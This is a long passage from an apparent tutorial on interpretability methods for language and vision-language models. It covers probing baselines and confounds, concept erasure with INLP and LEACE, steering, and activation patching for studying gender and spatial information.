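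Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge another reason to use a simple probe: it may show whether the information is in a form that later parts of the network can easily use. In a transformer, attention heads and feed-forward blocks begin by multiplying the (normalised) residual stream by matrices, so an attribute that lies along a direction is readily available to them, and a linear probe roughly tests for such a direction. Pimentel and colleagues point out that nobody had rigorously defined ease of extraction, and call for work on it. Code length is one candidate definition. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for reporting accuracy and probe complexity together, because either measure alone is easy to game.

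A probing result needs a baseline, whichever measure is used. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a transformer language model, with simple word vectors that ignore context. BERT gave higher estimates of information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, its advantage was at most 12 per cent.

For gender in photographs, the simplest baseline is a probe on the pixels. A photograph shrunk to 37 by 37 pixels has 4,107 colour values, close to the 4,096 dimensions of LLaVA-1.5's language model, so a pixel probe would be about the same size as a probe on the model's activations. If the pixel probe scored 80 per cent, the model's processing would be needed to explain only the other 17 points of the 97 per cent accuracy at layer 4.

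A second baseline uses a network with the same architecture and random weights. When Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, a linear probe scored 96.3 per cent on parts of speech, against 96.6 for ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity separated them better, at 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. The gap also depends on the attribute. Voita and Titov found that trained and random networks differed in accuracy by 2.1 points for parts of speech but 8.8 for phrase types. Random weights cannot have learned anything about women and men, so the part of a gender score that they reproduce comes from the pictures and the architecture.

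### A detector of scrubs

Neither baseline shows which feature of the photograph a probe relies on. Suppose the test set contains 100 women, 90 of them in scrubs, and 100 men, 10 of them in scrubs. A probe that outputs "woman" when it detects scrubs and "man" otherwise is right 180 times out of 200, or 90 per cent. A crossed test set removes the correlation by including equal numbers of women in scrubs, women without scrubs, men in scrubs and men without scrubs.

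| Person | Ordinary test set | Crossed test set | Scrubs detector correct | Mixed probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in scrubs | 90 | 50 | 100% | 98% |
| Woman in other clothes | 10 | 50 | 0% | 60% |
| Man in scrubs | 10 | 50 | 0% | 60% |
| Man in other clothes | 90 | 50 | 100% | 98% |
| Overall accuracy | | | 90% ordinary, 50% crossed | 94.2% ordinary, 79% crossed |

The mixed probe, which uses both scrubs and gender, is the more worrying case. On the ordinary test set, its accuracy would be almost the same as that of a probe that ignored clothes and was right 95 per cent of the time in every row. Their accuracies differ by 16 points on the crossed set.

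A probe for gender can give weight to scrubs even when the evidence for gender is strong. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that, even if one set of features separates the two classes perfectly, a linear classifier trained to maximise its margin will also give weight to a correlated feature if that feature separates the examples nearest the boundary. The margin is the distance from the boundary to those examples. Under mild conditions, logistic regression on separable data approaches the maximum-margin boundary if it trains for long enough without a penalty on its weights.

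A small example shows why. Let g measure evidence of gender, with positive values for women, and let s be 1 for scrubs and −1 for other clothes. The training set has four people:

- a woman in scrubs, with g = 1 and s = 1
- a woman in other clothes, with g = 3 and s = −1
- a man in other clothes, with g = −1 and s = −1
- a man in scrubs, with g = −3 and s = 1

A probe that uses only g and a probe that uses g + s both classify all four correctly, but the first has a margin of 1 and the second has a margin of 2/√2, or about 1.41. Training is therefore more likely to produce the g + s probe. For a man in scrubs whose appearance is less distinctive, say g = −0.8, g + s is 0.2 and this probe outputs "woman".

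The proof assumes that gender and scrubs occupy separate dimensions, which makes the probe's task easier than it usually is. Kumar and colleagues were mainly concerned with methods that erase whatever a probe has found, because those methods then damage the correlated feature too. They also propose a score for how much a classifier depends on the correlate. It compares accuracy on the minority groups (here, women in other clothes and men in scrubs) with that of a clean classifier:

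ψ = |1 − accuracy / clean accuracy|

A researcher would train a clean gender probe only on people dressed alike. With a clean-probe accuracy of 95 per cent, the mixed probe in the table has ψ = |1 − 60/95| ≈ 0.37.

A crossed set tests only the correlates that someone thought to cross. Hair, background, lighting and colour could each be confounds, as scrubs were. Matched pairs of pictures control more of them at once. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, built 355 pairs of construction scenes in which a worker stands either near an excavator or well away from it, with the setting, the machine and the worker's appearance held constant. Zhou kept both pictures of each pair together in either the training or the test data, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the scene.

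Pairs that differ only in apparent gender are harder to make, because people judge gender partly by hair and clothes. Researchers have to decide beforehand whether hair counts as a cue or a confound. If they hold it constant, they are testing only for the remaining parts of perceived gender.

Errors on the crossed set can also come from the model. If the model associates scrubs with women, it may shift its activations for a male nurse towards "woman", and even a probe that ignores clothing would then misclassify him. Training the gender probe on pictures without work clothes would help separate the two explanations, because the probe could not have learned to use scrubs as a cue. If its predictions for men in scrubs still shifted towards "woman", the model's association would be a plausible cause. An experiment with clothing colours uses a related idea.

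### An attribute the task never needed

Even if the probe passes all these tests and gender is easy to extract at layer 12, the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this possibility by training models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of models only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help distinguish the answers. For comparison, they trained other models on the same amount of ordinary data.

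In one type of model, a probe for tense scored 82.79 per cent when the model had been trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.93 per cent when it had been trained normally. Guessing would score 50. The scores were similarly close when the probe tested whether the subject or object was singular. The words in the probe's test set did not appear in its training set, so memorising them cannot account for the scores.

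Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When that type of model started with random vectors and was trained on the full data, its tense score was 61.4 per cent instead of 82.48. LLaVA similarly starts from CLIP's image encoder, so if gender is decodable inside LLaVA, it may be left over from CLIP's training and irrelevant to the user's question. Ravichander and colleagues also found, in a set of synthetic tasks, that models encoded attributes well above chance even when those attributes were pure noise for the task.

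Zhou's construction scenes show a milder form of the same gap in current VLMs. Probes could tell near from far workers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.82 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the models called 74 and 100 per cent of the safe scenes hazardous. Distance had some effect on their answers, since the near picture got the higher hazard score in 79 and 73 per cent of pairs, but the presence of a worker had two to three times as much influence. A probe's score doesn't measure this difference in influence. To find out how much a model relies on an attribute, researchers have to change the input or the activations and measure how the answer changes.

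### Whose judgement the labels record

A gender probe learns to reproduce its labels, and in image sets such as FairFace the labels are annotators' impressions of strangers. An accuracy of 97 per cent is therefore the rate at which the probe agrees with those impressions. Suppose the annotators match people's own descriptions of themselves in 94 per cent of cases. With two categories, the probe could match those descriptions in anything from 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on how many of its disagreements with the annotators are over people they mislabelled. The annotators' impressions may be the right target for a study of how models treat apparent gender, but they would be the wrong one for claims about gender identity.

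Majority votes such as FairFace's also hide disagreement. If each of the three workers independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing "woman" for an ambiguous face, the recorded label is "woman" with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

No probe can predict such a label correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time on average. If a tenth of the photographs have labels like this and the rest are clear, the best possible probe would score 96.5 per cent, and differences between layers above that level would be noise. Keeping every annotator's answer would let researchers check whether the probe's predictions are less certain for the faces that annotators disagree about.

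Binary labels also limit what a probe can find. A probe trained on them assigns every person probabilities of "woman" and "man" that sum to one, including people whom FACET's annotators would place outside both categories. A score near 0.5 for such a person might mean that the model encodes an in-between appearance, or just that the probe's training data contained no similar examples.

Labeling errors can undermine even the crossed test. If annotators take a man for a woman because of his scrubs, the scrubs detector is scored as correct when it classifies him as a woman. Hiding the clothes while annotators judge gender, or asking the people in the photographs their gender, would keep clothing from influencing the labels.

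### When a probe fails

A linear probe's score depends on the probe, the data and how the researcher pooled the tokens, so a high score does not prove much about the model, nor does a low score prove that an attribute is absent. With 50 test photographs, a score of 60 per cent has a Wilson interval from 46 to 72 per cent, which is compatible with both chance and a useful amount of information.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model's activations contain the route that the model did not choose in a small symbolic world. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 2.0 per cent, while a baseline that had only the text and the model's choice scored 19.5 per cent. In a later experiment, decoding reached 52.1 per cent where chance was 50, even though the probe had passed checks on signals known to be present. Sion concludes only that this instrument did not find the routes in the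 cases tested, and does not claim that the model lacks them.

When a probe finds no signal, a researcher can measure how strong a signal would have to be for the probe to detect it. Truong did this for a null result about training runs by adding an artificial signal and finding how strong it had to be for the analysis to detect it. For gender, one could add a small vector to the model's activations for all the examples of women and shrink it until the probe no longer detected it. That would support a claim that any linear signal is weaker than a given size, at least for signals of the kind tested.

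A more flexible probe can detect information encoded in other ways. When Hewitt and Liang predicted which word in a sentence another depends on, a simple bilinear probe scored 89.0 per cent and a network with two hidden layers scored 93.9 per cent. But flexible probes can also memorise labels. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on this task and 93.0 per cent on random labels.

Sometimes a linear probe does poorly because of how it was trained, and another linear method does better on the same activations, as Decoder-as-a-Probe did for colours.

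## Does the model use what the probe found?

To test whether a model uses what a linear probe has found, researchers can change the activations along the probe's direction at one layer, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the resulting answer with the model's normal one.

### Removing a direction and adding one

Let h be an activation and v a direction of length 1. The number h · v is the component of h along v. Projecting the direction out subtracts that component:

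h ← h − (h · v) v

Steering adds the same multiple of the direction to every activation:

h ← h + βv

In the margin example, each of the four people is a point (g, s), where g is evidence of gender and s is 1 for scrubs and −1 for other clothes. With v = (1, 0), projection moves the woman in other clothes from (3, −1) to (0, −1), which leaves no evidence of gender either way. Steering with β = −4 moves her to (−1, −1), the same point as the man in other clothes. Projection tests whether the answer depends on the component, while steering tests whether the answer changes with it.

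### Iterative nullspace projection

A single projection often leaves enough information for a new probe to succeed. In response, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the activations.
2. Project out the direction the classifier uses. (What remains lies in the classifier's nullspace, where its weighted sum is always zero.)
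3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

For the four people, the maximum-margin classifier uses g + s, so the first round projects out the direction (1, 1)/√2. The table shows the result and that of LEACE, a later method.

| Person | Original (g, s) | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
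| Woman in scrubs | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Woman in other clothes | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Man in other clothes | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Man in scrubs | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Mean squared change | | 2 | 6 | 4 |

After one round, a new classifier can still get three of the four right by using g − s. The second round removes that direction too, which erases all the remaining information, including the information about scrubs. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the loss is less drastic, but each round for a two-class attribute still deletes one dimension.

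Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, using words that lean towards "he" or "she". Before erasure, a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds of erasure, its accuracy fell to 49.3 per cent, but a small network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent. The method had erased gender only for linear classifiers, and most of a transformer's layers are not linear.

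Many rounds of projection may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) repeated the gender experiments with a single projection along the difference between the group means. This prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as the 35 rounds did, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

### LEACE

One projection can be enough because of a theorem in *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023). It shows that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, if and only if all groups have the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because, under a convex loss, a linear predictor performs no better on the individual activations than it would if each were replaced by its group's mean. If the means are equal, that replacement gives the predictor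 the same input for every group, so it can't distinguish them.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

1. Subtract the overall mean μ.
2. Whiten the activations, which means transforming the space so that they vary equally in all directions and no two dimensions are correlated.
3. Find the component along the line between the group means in the whitened space.
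4. Undo the whitening for that component and subtract it from the original activation.

For two groups with mean difference d and an invertible overall covariance matrix Σ, the steps reduce to

h ← h − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

In the example, g has variance 5, s has variance 1 and their covariance is −1. The mean difference d is (4, 0), so Σ⁻¹d = (1, 1). The formula therefore subtracts g + s from the first coordinate and nothing from the second. Women and men then occupy the same two points, and s is unchanged. Setting g to zero would also equalise the means, but with a mean squared change of 5 instead of 4.

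The formula distinguishes the direction the best probe uses, g + s, from the direction in which the groups differ on average, which is g alone. LEACE measures along the probe's direction and subtracts along g, whereas INLP uses the probe's direction for both.

Even when women and men have equal means, a linear classifier may still be able to tell them apart within an occupation. Suppose that along some direction female nurses and male drivers score 1, while male nurses and female drivers score −1. If the four groups are the same size, women and men both average zero, so LEACE would change nothing, yet the direction separates female from male nurses perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed this problem and, for data with occupation labels, trained each round's classifier on people from a single occupation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise distinguishes erasure across a whole data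 set from erasure within each group. It also warns that a linear score can still rank people by the attribute after their group means are equal. Anyone who tests whether a model writes "she" for nurses should therefore check the erasure among nurses.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used erasure to test what information BERT uses when it predicts words from their context. The researchers took BERT's final activation for each word, erased one grammatical property from it with INLP, and measured how often the output layer still predicted the right word.

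Deleting dimensions can harm a model whatever they contain, so the first control was to remove the same number of random directions and compare the results. The second was to give the output layer the correct value of the erased property and retrain that layer. If accuracy recovered, the missing property was enough to explain the drop.

With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of the words correctly, which was easy because the words were visible in the input. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

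| Property | Majority guess | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
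| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, random removal lowered it by about 4, and restoring the labels brought it back. The top row is much less informative, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 activation dimensions at random lowered accuracy almost as much as the targeted erasure did.

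Probes could easily decode where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not hurt performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the task was about 0.09. With only six data points, it would have had to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence that probes can find information the model doesn't use. That result depends on the task, however. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random removal.

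They also erased properties at earlier layers. With visible words, probes decoded coarse part of speech with over 80 per cent accuracy at every layer, but erasure did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. With hidden words, erasure did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes decoded the property accurately only towards the last layers. A researcher looking for where BERT handles parts of speech would choose different layers depending on whether they used probe accuracy or the effect of erasure.

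### Accurate probes with inert directions

An intervention can also fail because the probe's direction is a poor one. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. They split the activations into uncorrelated directions. If a direction has variance σ² and covariance c with the target, the probe gives it the weight

w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

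where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Suppose the activations vary a lot along one direction (variance 4, covariance 0.4) and hardly at all along another (variance 0.0001, covariance 0.001). Without a penalty, the weights are 0.1 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the direction in which next to nothing happens. With λ/n = 0.1, they are about 0.098 and 0.01, and the order reverses.

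To test this on a real language model, Emneby and colleagues trained probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations on 8,000 prompts. They then replaced the component along the probe's direction in the activation for a person born in, say, the 1920s with the same component for someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade should move towards the second person's.

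Swapping with the unpenalised probe left the squared distance from the second person's decade at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A penalised probe reduced it to 7.1, and a direction trained on the outcomes of such swaps, using distributed alignment search, reduced it to 6.4. The order was reversed for prediction on the probes' own data, where the unpenalised probe had by far the smallest error.

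Testing on held-out data revealed the bad probe in this case, but not in a small transformer trained on synthetic sequences. There, the unpenalised probe predicted new data about ten times better than the penalised one, but steering with it still had almost no effect. Researchers usually choose the penalty by test accuracy, which here would have selected the direction that was ineffective for steering.

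Emneby and colleagues instead chose the penalty that gave the smallest intervention error and reported that error on the same data, so their figure of 7.1 may be slightly optimistic. Their theory covers numerical targets, while gender probes are usually logistic. Still, if projecting out the direction found by an unpenalised gender probe has no effect, it is as plausible that the probe found the wrong direction as that the model doesn't use gender.

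Even when a direction affects the model's output, the features most similar to it may not be responsible. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with a direction that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98. They told the model to answer deceptively and removed either the whole direction or 16 of the 16,384 features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

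| What they removed at layer 20 | Share of True/False answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features close to the direction that also strongly affect the output, judging by its gradient | 12.1% |
| The 16 features closest to the direction | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. Removing the 16 features closest to the probe's direction flipped fewer, although they accounted for more of the activation's length (13.9 against 5.7 per cent), so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference. Selecting features by closeness ignores how often and how strongly they are active.

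This result comes from one model, one layer and one dictionary, but researchers could easily make the same mistake with social concepts. A researcher might find that the entry closest to a gender probe is active on pictures of women, name it "woman", and delete it to make the model's answers less dependent on gender. The answers could still depend on gender through other entries in the dictionary.

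### Two tests on multimodal models

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, used steering to find out when spatial information affects the answers of ten VLMs. They asked in which quarter of a picture an object was, with four options. For each quarter they computed the mean activation C at the word naming the object, then moved new activations from one quarter towards another:

h ← h + α(C_target − C_source)

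The effect of steering with α = 5 was measured as the rate at which the model switched to the target answer, minus the rate for random changes of the same size. Steering had almost no effect in the early layers, where earlier research had found these directions. The effect peaked between layers 8 and 16 in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and between layers 20 and 32 in larger ones.

The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the layer. When Wang and Xu added "Let's think step by step", the effect on the first answer token nearly vanished in eight of the ten models. Asking the models to describe where they saw the object restored it in all ten. The loss was also confined to steering at the object's name. In InternVL3-8B, steering at the last token of the prompt still worked with step-by-step prompts, and it worked better than steering at the name (a net 46 per cent of answers at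 layer 20, against 11 per cent at layer 12).

The information had not disappeared at the object's name either. In the same model, steering there still raised the target answer's score under the step-by-step prompt, though not enough to make it the top answer. In three models that performed reasonably with such prompts, steering there also lowered the accuracy of the full written answers by 13 to 16 points. A gender direction that has no effect at one token of a prompt may therefore affect the output at another token, or later in the answer.

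*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), instead removed directions to test whether models trained on images use visual representations to solve spatial problems posed only in text. It took the difference between a model's average text and image vectors as the direction, then compared how much removing it harmed performance on spatial and logical tasks. In Chameleon-7B, projecting out this direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on following instructions to move around a grid and raised it by 5.6 points on evaluating logical expressions.

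BAGEL, which both interprets and generates images, has separate direction vectors for its two image pathways. A probe restricted to the interpreting pathway's direction was right 73 per cent of the time, but removing that direction did not selectively affect spatial tasks. Removing 16 directions at once lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and by 32.3 points on control tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the information is there but entangled with general abilities. Linear removal could not show whether the model uses it for spatial reasoning.

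### What a result entitles a researcher to conclude

Results from projection and steering can conflict, so it helps to consider them together. The table applies when the attribute is decodable and random directions of the same size have little effect.

| Projecting the direction out | Steering along it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer | Changes the answer as predicted | The model uses information along this direction, at this layer and token, for this question. |
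| Changes the answer | Has no clear effect | Later layers depend on the component, but adding a constant doesn't reproduce the pattern they need. |
| Has no effect | Changes the answer as predicted | Later layers can respond to the direction, but this answer did not require it. |
| Has no effect | Has no effect | This direction does not matter here. The model may still use the attribute elsewhere or in another form. |

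Chameleon-7B fits the second row. Removing the direction impaired its navigation, but adding a constant amount of it never reliably helped. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model relies on how the component along this direction varies from token to token.

None of these results identifies the component that wrote the information. Finding the source requires interventions on individual components, such as activation replacement.

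### Changes for the wrong reason

A changed answer is weak evidence that the model uses a direction if the intervention has damaged the model in general. In BAGEL, removing the generating pathway's direction hurt performance on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on the logical controls. But at the same strength, accuracy fell by 53.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 25.2 points on LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning. The apparent selectivity therefore depended on the choice of control tasks.

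For the nurse, reasonable controls would include the colour of the scrubs, the number of people, and some questions unrelated to the picture. Random directions should match the real one in the amount removed as well as the number of dimensions, since removing a direction along which activations are large removes more of the activation. When Zhang and colleagues matched this amount in Chameleon, random directions had no selective effect on spatial tasks (−1.9 points, with a spread of 3.6), while the real direction had an effect of 15.2.

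Interventions can also produce activations that no input would. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and colleagues (2024) that such activations may trigger pathways the network never normally uses. The woman in other clothes, for example, starts at (3, −1). Steering her along the probe's direction, (1, 1)/√2, until she scores like a man puts her at (1, −3), and nobody in the data has a clothing value of −3. Wang and Xu use α = 5, which moves activations by five times the distance between the group means. Their random controls move activations equally far, but they don't show how the model responds to spatial differences of ordinary size.

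Projection has a less obvious version of this problem, because zero is not always a neutral value. If women average 10 along a direction and men average 6, setting everyone to zero moves them all well past the men's average. In BAGEL's generating pathway, the direction accounted for 47 to 58 per cent of the activations' squared length at the layers tested, but only 0.4 to 3.2 per cent after the researchers subtracted the mean. Most of what the projection removed was therefore an offset shared by all inputs. Setting the component to its mean instead of zero avoids this. LEACE does this for the component it measures, which lies along Σ⁻¹d. Copying the value from another real input also keeps the component itself within its normal range.

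### Attributes that survive erasure

A null result is just as easy to misread. If the model has two copies of an attribute and either is enough, removing one changes nothing. Suppose it gives the right pronoun in 90 per cent of cases with both copies or either one, and in 50 per cent with neither. Two experiments that each removed a different copy would find no effect, although removing both would lower accuracy by 40 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suspect such copies in Emu3, another model that generates images. Removing the direction from its early layers damaged the various tasks in almost the same pattern as removing it from its late layers, with a correlation of 0.97.

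Later layers can also rebuild erased information. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes at later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Erasing it in the second half of the network lowered their accuracy by 17 to 46 points. The later layers may have recovered part of speech from nonlinear information that INLP leaves behind, or from other words through attention. In a VLM, erasing gender at the last token of the prompt leaves it in the image tokens, and a later attention head can copy it back.

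Belrose and colleagues' concept scrubbing applies LEACE to every layer in turn. If layer 13 makes the attribute linearly decodable again, the next erasure removes it before layer 14 can use it. This is a better test than erasing at a single layer of whether the model needs the attribute at all, but it can't show at which layer the model needs it. Each additional erasure also removes whatever correlates with the attribute, so controls for general damage become more important.

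## How does swapping activations between two runs locate a component?

Unlike erasure and steering, activation replacement doesn't require the researcher to find a direction first. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that should get different answers, copies one component's activation from the first run into the second, and checks how far the second answer moves towards the first. The component can be an attention head, a feed-forward block or the whole residual stream at one token.

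### Three runs

Suppose a photograph shows a nurse who looks like a woman, and an edited version shows a man in the same scrubs beside the same bed. The model is about to write "she" or "he". It gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. The researcher records the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original photograph. The logit difference is 2.0, and the researcher saves the activations.
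2. In the altered run, the model processes the edited photograph, and the difference is −1.0.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the edited photograph again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. Later layers continue from there as usual. The difference is now 1.1.

Changing the photograph moved the output by 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0, and copying the component's activation moved it back by 1.1 − (−1.0) = 2.1. Copying therefore recovered 2.1 / 3.0, or 70 per cent, of the change.

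To write this in general, let Y(x, z) be the output when the model's input is x and the component has the value it would take on input z. With c for the clean input and a for the altered one,

total effect = Y(c, c) − Y(a, a)

indirect effect = Y(a, c) − Y(a, a)

direct effect = Y(c, a) − Y(a, a)

share recovered = indirect effect / total effect

The direct effect is the effect of changing the photograph while the component's value stays fixed. To measure it, the researcher runs the model on the original photograph while holding the component at its altered value. If that gives a logit difference of 0.2, the direct effect is 1.2. The direct and indirect effects then add up to 3.3, which is more than the total effect. This can happen because later layers are not linear. A recovery of 70 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the network accounts for 30 per cent, and the shares of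 several components need not add up to 100 per cent.

Some recoveries are guaranteed. Copying all of LLaVA's image tokens at the input to the language model amounts to swapping the photograph, so it recovers everything. So does copying the last token's vector after the final layer, because the model computes its next word from that vector alone. The layers in between are informative, as in these invented figures for a 32-layer language model:

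| Residual stream copied after layer | All image tokens | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 100% | 0% |
| 8 | 97% | 1% |
| 16 | 45% | 40% |
| 24 | 4% | 95% |
| 32 | 0% | 100% |

Most of the information that decides the pronoun reaches the last token between layers 8 and 24. The researcher would next copy the outputs of individual attention heads in those layers from one run to the other to find which heads moved that information.

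### Gender in GPT-2

The formulas come from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians developed for questions such as whether a drug helps patients directly or because its side effects lead them to take aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models. The paper measured bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The paper defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

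To measure an indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and gave one neuron at that word the value it has for "man". This reverses the procedure above, since it puts an altered value into the original run. They used 2,873 prompts, built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in the same network with random weights.

Replacing about 4 per cent of the neurons matched the effect of replacing all of them, and more than half of that 4 per cent were in the word embeddings and the first layer. For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as the possible endings. Replacing ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of replacing all of them, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5, in the middle of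 the network. The location of the gender effect within the same model therefore depends on the sentence and the type of component.

Single neurons seemed to have very little effect. Their separate indirect effects in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, while replacing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another. Some of this apparent amplification could come from measuring effects as changes in a ratio, because such changes multiply. If ten components each raise the ratio by 60 per cent, their separate effects add up to 6, but together they multiply the ratio by 1.6¹⁰, or about 110. The logarithm of the ratio is the logit difference between the two pronouns, and on that scale each of the ten adds 0.47 whether or not the others are active.

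### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to factual recall in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, calling their version causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL should continue with "Seattle". For the altered run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens (here "The Space Needle"). The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors. They then restored activations from the unaltered run one at a time.

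Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right word by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. At the same token, restoring the outputs of feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6.

A restored residual stream could be passing on information that other components still have to process. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored it while keeping the feed-forward blocks at that token fixed at their altered outputs. Restoring the lowest layers now had no effect, but restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Keeping the attention outputs fixed instead did not produce this pattern. The lowest layers' effect therefore depended on the middle feed-forward blocks processing the restored information.

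### Altering an image without destroying it

A researcher can replace the Space Needle in a sentence with another landmark, but a photograph has no such obvious substitute. The first tool for tracing a VLM used noise instead. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) studied BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. At every layer of BLIP's question encoder, text tokens take information from image vectors through cross-attention, and a decoder then writes the answer. The researchers scrambled all 577 image vectors with random noise, then restored one token at one layer at a time.

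Palit and colleagues tested 200 questions about colours, a task on which BLIP was right 80 per cent of the time. In the question encoder, only the last of the 12 layers had much effect, and in the decoder only the last three. They suggest that either the model does not combine image and text until the end, or the final layers override earlier ones. The second explanation is plausible in BLIP because if a researcher restores a token at layer 3, cross-attention at layers 4 to 11 adds more information from the scrambled image. No encoder layer follows layer 11, so a token restored there is not changed in this way.

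Palit and colleagues also had to judge how strong the noise should be. They tried values from 0.1 to 30 and settled on 5, because weak noise leaves little to restore and very strong noise makes restoration impossible. They could not explain why BLIP's performance did not fall steadily as the noise increased.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) replaced noise with matched pairs of real photographs in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*. One pair shows a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. Another set contains black-and-white faces with different expressions, and the model answers questions such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" They ran BLIP and LLaVA-1.5 on such pairs and copied the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks between runs.

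Copying feed-forward outputs had strong effects in the middle layers of both models with matched pairs, but only the last layer stood out with noise. When the researchers used an image generator to edit one detail of a photograph, the results for BLIP resembled those from the real pairs. The choice of alteration therefore affects the conclusion about where the model processes an image. Golovanesky and colleagues prefer the pairs, partly because the results agree with those from swapping words in the question and with earlier findings about middle layers in language models. That agreement is encouraging, but no one has independently established which layers of BLIP distinguish a puppy from a goat.

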